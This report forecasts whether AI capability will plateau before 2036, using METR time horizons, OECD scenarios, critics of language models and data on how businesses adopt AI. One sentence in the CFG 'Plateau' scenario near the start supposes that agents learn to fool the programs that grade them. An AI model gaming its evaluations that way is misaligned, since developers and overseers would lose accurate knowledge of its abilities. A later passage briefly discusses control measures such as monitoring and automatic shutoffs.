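# Forecasting a plateau of useful but non-general AI, and what it would mean for safety

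## What a plateau of useful but non-general AI would look like

An AI plateau is a period of years in which the range of work the most capable AI systems can do unaided grows little, even if the systems become cheaper and more widely used. These systems are the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train them in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for results that score well. Both stages use computing power, or compute, and for more than a decade developers have improved models largely by using more of it.

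As of December 2026, measurements show no plateau in AI capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November paper for the nonprofit METR, which tests what AI systems can do, reported fast gains. The plateau is a forecast about later years, and governments and think tanks plan for it alongside more dramatic futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has a scenario called "Plateau" in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In this scenario, training data runs short, models still make basic reasoning errors, and agents learn to fool the programs that grade them. By 2027, competition has moved to smaller and cheaper models that run locally.

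### Four claims that share a name

People who say that AI is levelling off may mean that next year's best model will be no more capable than this year's, but they often mean only that capability is rising in some kinds of work and not in others. The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Its analysts caution that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

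Other people mean an economic plateau, in which AI keeps getting more able but firms, hospitals and public offices take years to put it to use. Still others expect growth in inputs such as compute, data or investment to slow.

Growth in compute, capability and deployment can slow at different times. Better algorithms could keep raising capability after compute growth slows, and a capable system can sit unused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical AI which matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years before wide deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, deployment and the transformation of society for this reason. It cites a large survey whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform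 people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

This report studies a plateau in AI capability. That could be a general halt, or a decade in which AI improves at coding and proofs but still can't do the rest of skilled work. Slow adoption doesn't count, because if a hospital declines to buy a system that could run its records office, others could still use or misuse that system. A slowdown in inputs could cause a plateau, but whether it would be enough to do so is a separate question.

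A plateau forecast must be testable, and benchmark charts are a poor test. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Progress that slows on one measure of capability may look steady on another, so "hitting the wall" can be an artefact of the chosen measure. The ability to do jobs is a cruder measure, but the results are harder to dispute. The forecast therefore holds if, from December 2026 to December 2036, no AI system becomes able to take over most skilled jobs without human direction.

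In this forecast, a skilled job is one that normally takes professional training or years of practice and that people do mainly with information rather than with their hands, so poor robotics alone would not make the forecast correct. Taking over a job means doing all of it to the standard an employer expects of a competent person, including the parts that have to be learned along the way. "Without direction" means that people still set the overall aim and budget, but they don't divide the work into tasks, supply the background or check each result. If a system did all this in a convincing trial across a broad sample of occupations, the forecast would be wrong, even if the law forbade the system's use and no employer ever adopted it.

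The plateau test sets a ceiling on what AI can do, but progress below that ceiling can be more or less flat. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) imagines a 2027 in which gains in raw intelligence have become slow and costly, and about 4% of people are still cleverer than the best models. Superintelligence never arrives in this scenario, but the plateau forecast still fails because AI workers are good enough for most jobs. If AI instead improved gradually until it could take over 45% of skilled jobs in 2036, the outcome would pass the test, even though progress would hardly have been flat. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sets a similar ceiling in its "Slow Burn" scenario, where AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, and it also treats adoption as a separate uncertainty.

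### Tool, agent and general AI

A "tool", in the sense that matters for a plateau, is AI that works under human direction, however many steps it takes on its own. The term covers more than programs that wait for a question and answer it. Many of today's products are agents, AI systems that pursue a task through a long series of steps, choosing actions, running software and adjusting to the results. A coding agent that works on a bug overnight is still a tool, because a person picked the bug, set the limits and will decide in the morning whether to accept the repair.

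Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition that also requires human-level handling of physical objects. Here, AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including learning new work as it goes, with or without a body. Non-general AI matches or beats experts at many tasks but cannot take over most of a skilled job without human direction. Some systems could fit neither of these last two definitions. For example, a system able to take over 60% of skilled jobs would end the plateau but could still fall short of AGI.

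### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the argument about plateaus uses the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person about a second. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial program run thirty times faster.

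Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times; for 21 tasks without such timings the researchers estimated it. Each AI agent got about eight attempts at each task, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

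p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of 40 to 60 minutes.

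A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. The person is also someone who does not know the project well. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A model with a long horizon is therefore more like an able newcomer than an experienced colleague. Models also did worse on messier tasks of the same length, for instance where they had little feedback or had to search for the relevant information.

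If models can already do nearly every task in the collection, the measured horizon can flatten because the test has too few harder tasks, and this could be mistaken for a plateau in capability. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection by January and was already working to raise its upper limit again.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The fullest official description of a plateau comes from Hobbs and colleagues at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Bengio and colleagues included a shorter version in the *International AI Safety Report*. Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, which they consider plausible but do not assign probabilities. To make the scenarios concrete, they extended the time horizons that METR had published by 2025 under four different rules.

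| Scenario | The best AI systems in 2030 | Rule for the software horizon | 50% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025 | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days (48 hours) |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators | Doubles every seven months | 24 days (576 hours) |
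| Progress accelerates | Human-level remote workers | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month (more than 730 hours) |

The hours in brackets matter because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which makes their day 24 hours long. Two such days are six eight-hour working days, and 24 such days are more than three months of full-time work.

The OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario is the closest to the plateau. In it, AI systems handle text, speech, images and video, and quickly do short, clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours. They have wide knowledge and can do some university-level mathematics, but they still make things up. People have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and review the output. The systems have no robust way to learn new skills, and their memory is limited to notes and snapshots. They lose track on longer tasks, cannot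 join smoothly in a conversation among several people, and handle physical objects only in tightly controlled settings. The OECD grades AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 for human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and in this scenario the leading systems of 2030 score the same.

The projected horizons vary widely, from four hours for software to four minutes for finding something on real websites and three minutes for operating an ordinary computer. Hobbs and colleagues add two variants that depart slightly from a flat plateau. In "AI as a narrow tool", problem-solving improves in fields such as coding, theorem proving or medical diagnosis but doesn't spread to others. In "simple AI agents", systems get better at monitoring their own progress, enough to do simple computer tasks reliably and to take on harder software work. Both variants fit the definition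 of a plateau given above, and the first is almost exactly the case in which capability rises only in some kinds of work.

Hobbs and colleagues describe several possible causes of such a plateau. Larger training runs and more reasoning training could stop producing worthwhile gains, compute or data could run short, investment could collapse, or researchers could fail to find another idea as fruitful as the transformer, the 2017 design that made modern language models possible. They also say that public caution or government policy could stall progress. Against this scenario, they point out that researchers have found better algorithms at a steady rate since 2012, and that even disappointing scaling should deliver some improvement.

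The evidence behind these scenarios stops in October 2025, and part of "progress stalls" has already proved wrong. Its ceiling for software time horizons in 2030 was four hours, but Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR has added longer and harder tasks since 2025, and the exact values are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12, about three times the ceiling. One more doubling would also exceed the 48 hours in "progress slows". The description of systems too scatterbrained to work as independent agents no longer fits in software, and models have gone well beyond "some" university-level mathematics.

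Other parts of the description have held up better. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment, such as designing evaluations, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies also looks harder than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Naam, finds that 80% horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI records on its own internal work. Software time horizons also don't measure lasting memory, learning on the job or physical skill, three of the gaps that Hobbs and colleagues stress most.

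AI can no longer plateau at its 2025 level, but it could still plateau later. Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow for rapid progress until 2027, followed by a plateau. Systems at the start of that plateau could complete several days of a programmer's work, which would make them more useful and more dangerous than anything in "progress stalls".

Some researchers expect a plateau because they think present training methods will stop producing gains before they reach general ability. Others expect AI to keep improving but to spread through the economy as slowly as earlier technologies did, so the decade would feel like a plateau to most people. A third group thinks AI-run research will prevent any plateau from lasting. This group includes Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that AI will be able to replace the human researchers at a leading AI company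 in 2027.

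## The view that present methods stop short of general ability

Some prominent researchers think that large language models, which are trained on text and underlie nearly every leading AI product, cannot reach general ability however far developers scale them up. One of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Brown University (2026) quoted him in April calling the industry's bet on human-level language models "complete BS". In Seoul in October, he said that present AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

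Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work showed the power of scaling, thinks the years of scaling ended in 2025. Now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", he says in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his 2024 complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Because of its age, the complaint is poor evidence of what he thinks now.

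Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, used to call his position a belief in a plateau. In June 2026 he said he regretted the word. He pointed out that each new chess engine easily beats the last, yet none will ever take over the world. He thinks language models may likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more.

Most of these critics expect AGI to come from some other method. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict the results of actions and can use those predictions to plan. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised a similar sum for a system that would learn from its own experience without imitating human data. Byrnes expects something closer to the brain's way of learning, and thinks ten or twenty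 years is more than enough time to invent and scale up a new technique. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If the critics are right about language models, there could be a plateau, but it would last only until one of these alternatives worked.

### Rewards need results that can be scored

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but few jobs allow this kind of automatic checking. A program can't test whether a merger negotiation was handled well, for example, and when a project fails after a year, it is hard to tell which of the many decisions to penalize.

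Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, applies this view to the most famous AI result of 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" and then listed advantages that other fields lack. Alpöge guided the work for months. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the result. Lean came with mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Marcus doubts that any of this helps much in biology, business or robotics. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov,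 which changed little outside chess.

In IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun instead attributes the same successes to the predictable sequences in code and mathematics, which suit a system trained to predict the next word. He says most information in the physical world is far harder to predict.

The Deep Blue comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model whose gains in mathematics could carry over to other work. Developers also reward models with scores from people and, increasingly, from other AI systems, which extends training to tasks that no program can check. And the limits of what models can do within mathematics have moved quickly. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models could not yet be better than people at every part of the subject,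 because they work so fast that they would then have produced far more new results than they had. In October, OpenAI released a broad range of new results from one unpublished model.

Marcus replied in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to judge whether the system was "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever". He is right that proofs alone cannot settle this; the evidence has to come from measurements of real work.

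### Why a fixed model may not learn on the job

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers, and the developer freezes them before release. After that, the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but it starts each conversation with no memory of the last unless it keeps notes.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that better notes and longer context windows won't fix this. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. No set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without the twenty years of learning in between, and in his view no context window could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

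He explains the difficulty with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Concepts in linear algebra also build on each other. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If understanding takes more steps than there are layers, the model runs out of steps. It can write down a partial thought, but it then processes that note with the same weights, which were not trained on matrices. A student could learn the subject from the same books in weeks or months, because study changes her brain.

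In the discussion under the essay, one critic replied that writing removes the limit on steps, because the model can put into words whatever its last layers work out, and its first layers can then start from those words. The critic added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer. Another critic objected that the same reasoning, applied ten years ago, would have ruled out AI that completes eight-hour software tasks. Byrnes said a system that has read billions of lines of code can do those tasks by recombining what it knows, without any real learning.

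This last answer weakens the case for a plateau. Starting a job usually means learning an employer's software, clients and habits, which is much closer to recombination than to inventing linear algebra. Byrnes does think models fail more often in unusual private codebases full of interlocking parts, so the gap could still matter in ordinary work. But his argument applies most strongly to founding new fields, which few skilled jobs require. He also warns against concluding from the essay that language models can't reach superintelligence.

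### Research on learning after deployment

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. One direct approach is to let a model work something out in its context window and then train it on the result. Doing this repeatedly tends to damage older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and retraining from scratch each time is very expensive.

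In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published a faster method, Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of extra weights for the main model. These weights approximate the effect of a long run of ordinary training on the document, so the model holds the material without using room in its context window. A reader cited this to Byrnes as evidence against his view. He called such ideas "cool" but did not accept them as real continual learning, which he thinks must keep building new knowledge on top of old, as people do over a career.

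Progress here is also hard to measure, since most tests measure what an agent can do rather than how much it improves with practice. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, has been designing benchmarks that measure learning. His work covers efficiency at database queries, tasks whose underlying facts change, and the ways agents' memories fail.

### How many examples a learner needs

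A learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours before getting a licence. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. According to Transformer, it can still drive in circles for no apparent reason.

LeCun's best-known calculation seems at first to support the same point. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. Each token is about three bytes, and he rounds the total to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

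But by this count the child has had about as much data as the model, so the calculation doesn't show how efficiently either one learns. LeCun's real claim is that people learn things about space and cause from sight that text barely covers. That claim has problems too, because people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else, and leading models already train on images as well as text.

A better reply to the efficiency argument is that a developer can train a model once and then copy it any number of times, while every human trainee starts again. Slow learning then matters mainly where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or one firm's procedures. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, rather than at learning in general. If so, their advantage may not extend to work on proteins, but it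 would still apply to most skilled jobs.

### Small errors over long tasks

A model that seldom makes mistakes can still fail most long jobs, because a long job gives it so many chances. Suppose every hour of a task, measured in skilled-human time, carries the same chance of a fatal error. A model with a 50% time horizon of h hours then completes a task of t hours with probability

p = 0.5^(t/h)

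and the longest task it completes with probability p is t = h · ln p / ln 0.5. For the best public models, with horizons of up to 27 hours, this means a 2.5% chance of failure per hour. For 80% success the formula gives 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours. For 99% it gives 27 × 0.0145, or 23 minutes.

The available data only roughly fit the assumption of a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR measured it at between a sixth and a quarter as long in 2025. If the measured ratio still holds, METR's own logistic curve gives lower figures than a constant failure rate does.

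| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.5 to 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 to 16 minutes |

The bottom row is extrapolated in both columns, because about eight attempts per task are too few to measure a 99% success rate. The logistic curve also implies that the risk per hour falls as tasks get longer. One likely reason is that some tasks are too hard for a model regardless of their length. If so, its failures do not come from errors that occur at a constant rate.

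Agents can also check their work. If an agent caught and repaired nine in ten of its fatal errors, its 99% horizon would rise tenfold, from 23 minutes to almost four hours. Coding agents can do this because they can run the code and see what breaks. An agent drafting a legal strategy has no comparable test, and it may miss the same flaw again when it rereads its draft.

Compounding errors would delay general ability more than prevent it. A model with a constant failure rate would need a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours, roughly a hundred times today's, to finish a task that takes a 40-hour week 99% of the time. Reaching that horizon would take just under four years if horizons doubled every seven months, as in the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario, or a little over five on the harshest version of the logistic curve. Both are well within the decade. Completing longer tasks at the same success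 rate is progress in reliability, so the forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* is wrong to list reliability among six problems on which language models have made no progress at all.

### What would prove the critics wrong

In July, LeCun gave physical examples of what is missing, including household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He would be wrong if systems built on language models achieved these things. But this test would not settle the plateau forecast, which concerns skilled information work. His claim about training on text alone could also remain true indefinitely, because developers already train on more than text.

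Marcus wants to know how OpenAI's mathematics system works, what it was trained on and how often it fails. He also argues that if AGI had arrived, Alpöge would not have had to guide the proof. By that standard, he should change his mind if an AI system did comparable work without an expert guiding it, in a field where computers can't check the answer. Chollet's contest implies that his objection would weaken if nobody could devise new puzzles that people find easy and AI can't solve. Sutskever's remark about an age of research doesn't include a test, but several more years of large gains from scale alone would count against it.

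Only Byrnes has described an experiment that could directly refute his view. His central prediction would be wrong if a model that had never seen linear algebra could learn it from textbooks in its context window, answer hard questions that the books don't cover, and develop the subject further. The experiment would require pretraining a capable model from scratch on text carefully filtered to remove linear algebra, and nobody had done this when Byrnes proposed it.

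## The view that AI will spread slowly like earlier technologies, and the adoption data

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, even if language models have none of the limits that LeCun and Marcus see in them. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. A "normal" technology in their sense can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did over decades.

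Some readers thought the essay predicted that AI capabilities would level off, especially after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they think neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were more explicit in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will hold back the transformation of society, which amounts to a forecast of an economic plateau.

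### Speed limits between the laboratory and the workplace

The argument depends on separating three processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, as people and firms adopt them and then change their work practices. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example. Language models led to AI code editors, people then used the editors to make simple apps, and the last stage would be extremely personalized software.

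The limits on invention are the weakest. Researchers tend to pursue the same popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and most now build on the transformer despite its known weaknesses. Limited chips and money also restrict what they can try. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slower because many products need data from real-world use to improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect more realistic data, which they used to improve the driving. This took more than two decades because each larger trial put people at risk. In office work, much of what an organization knows is unwritten and firms hesitate to share private data,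 so developers may have to repeat this process in every sector or even every company.

As evidence that AI spreads slowly, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of them use decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Even where mistakes do little harm, habits and workflows take time to change. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings.

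Some of these barriers reflect limits in capability. If a regulator forbids a system that works, the barrier is external, and the ten-year plateau test excludes it. But a competent new employee picks up unwritten knowledge within months, and the test requires an AI system to learn the same things along the way. A system that can't do this has the gap in ability that Byrnes describes, even though Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a delay in building applications.

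### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working alone. In chess, a human partner adds nothing to a strong program, because fast calculation decides the game. They think few real tasks are like this. To make their view testable, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions imply a limit on what AI can do, so the essay is not quite neutral about capability.

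*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that predicting protein shapes and proving theorems don't depend on speed either, and that AI has made progress on both that people had not managed in years of trying. This is a good objection to the claim that chess is a rare case, but it doesn't settle whether AI can beat a team of skilled forecasters at predicting an election, since chance limits everyone's accuracy.

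Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes will fail, because people will approve actions without checking them or companies that do check will lose to less careful competitors. To keep people in control, they prefer methods that engineers already use: auditing systems before release, monitoring them and calling in a person when they behave unexpectedly, building in automatic shutoffs, giving them access to as few files and tools as possible, and making their actions reversible. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

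If they are right, jobs will change. By 2036 a lawyer may spend most of her day checking and directing AI systems, so a plateau test based on the jobs of 2036 would be harder for AI to pass than one based on the jobs of 2026.

They think market forces will do much to keep AI under control, since unreliable systems lose money. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence. They admit that the market has worked less well for social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an account of human control.

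### Resilience, and who can skip the queue

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does harm when people deploy it, so they would place most defences at that point. For example, a marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so a refusal rule will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whoever wrote the message. The general aim is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

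The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) returns to this advice. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only months, so restricting access gains months at most. The paper argues that governments should instead pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs for years without giving hospitals any extra time to secure their networks.

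The main published objection, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), widens this exception. It is by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. The response argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals deliberate at length before buying a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own model for research, and if that research produces much better models, the company can use them to overcome the remaining obstacles.

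Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology that deployment differs from diffusion, because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people who seldom use its new capabilities. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

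They reply that a better model can't help AI companies remove obstacles outside the model, such as regulation and the time that experiments on people take. They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI research that produces better AI researchers. Their reply is convincing for hospitals but less so for software research inside an AI company, which involves few patients, regulators or unfamiliar customers.

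### How many firms and workers use AI

The longest-running official measure in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the Bureau questions 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The AI question covers use in the previous two weeks.

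According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% of businesses said in September 2023 that they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to cover use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Under the new wording, it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

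Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate by the end of June was in line with that. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. The actual rate in the autumn was slightly higher.

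Other measures produce very different results, mainly because they count different things. Brown (2026) points out in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that the Census figure counts a landscaping company with ten employees as much as a large bank. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount, so when an executive says a firm uses AI, all its employees are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows how much the choice changes the result by weighting the Census data both by firm and by headcount. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

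Payment records don't rely on anyone's memory. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and finds that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns that these businesses are Ramp customers, that the records miss free tools, and that a firm may pay for subscriptions its staff rarely open. He also reports a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which more than a third of respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

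| Measure | What counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms using AI in any function in the past two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same use, with large firms counting for more | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers using generative AI for their jobs | End of 2025 | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed | US firms, weighted by headcount | End of 2025 | 78% |
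| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | Published Feb 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries whose organizations use AI regularly | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| Ramp | US businesses in its sample that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau | US firms using AI in any function in the past two weeks | Late Oct 2026 | 25% |

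Health care complicates the claim that dangerous work adopts AI last. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three points above the national rate, according to Kent Applied. But the category includes child care, and nursing homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. A business could also answer yes to this survey because it uses software that drafts appointment letters, so adoption for diagnosis could still be very slow.

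### Hours, jobs and profits

Most adopters use AI lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters in the Census data used it in three or fewer business functions. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

In a 2025 study of usage records from ChatGPT's consumer accounts, OpenAI researchers and outside economists found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The study left out business accounts, so it understates professional use.

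Light use of AI leaves little trace in economic statistics because it raises productivity only slightly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an estimate that in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each productivity figure is a quarter of the matching hours figure, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. If everyone used AI as much as those executives do, for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, it would assist with 3.75% of working time. At the same 25% gain, output per hour would rise by a little under 1%, which few managers could distinguish from the year's other fluctuations.

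Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, they expect it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%. Employees at such firms expect AI to add jobs.

Businesses' answers to the Census Bureau also show little change in employment from AI. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of responses reported that AI had increased a business's headcount over six months, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

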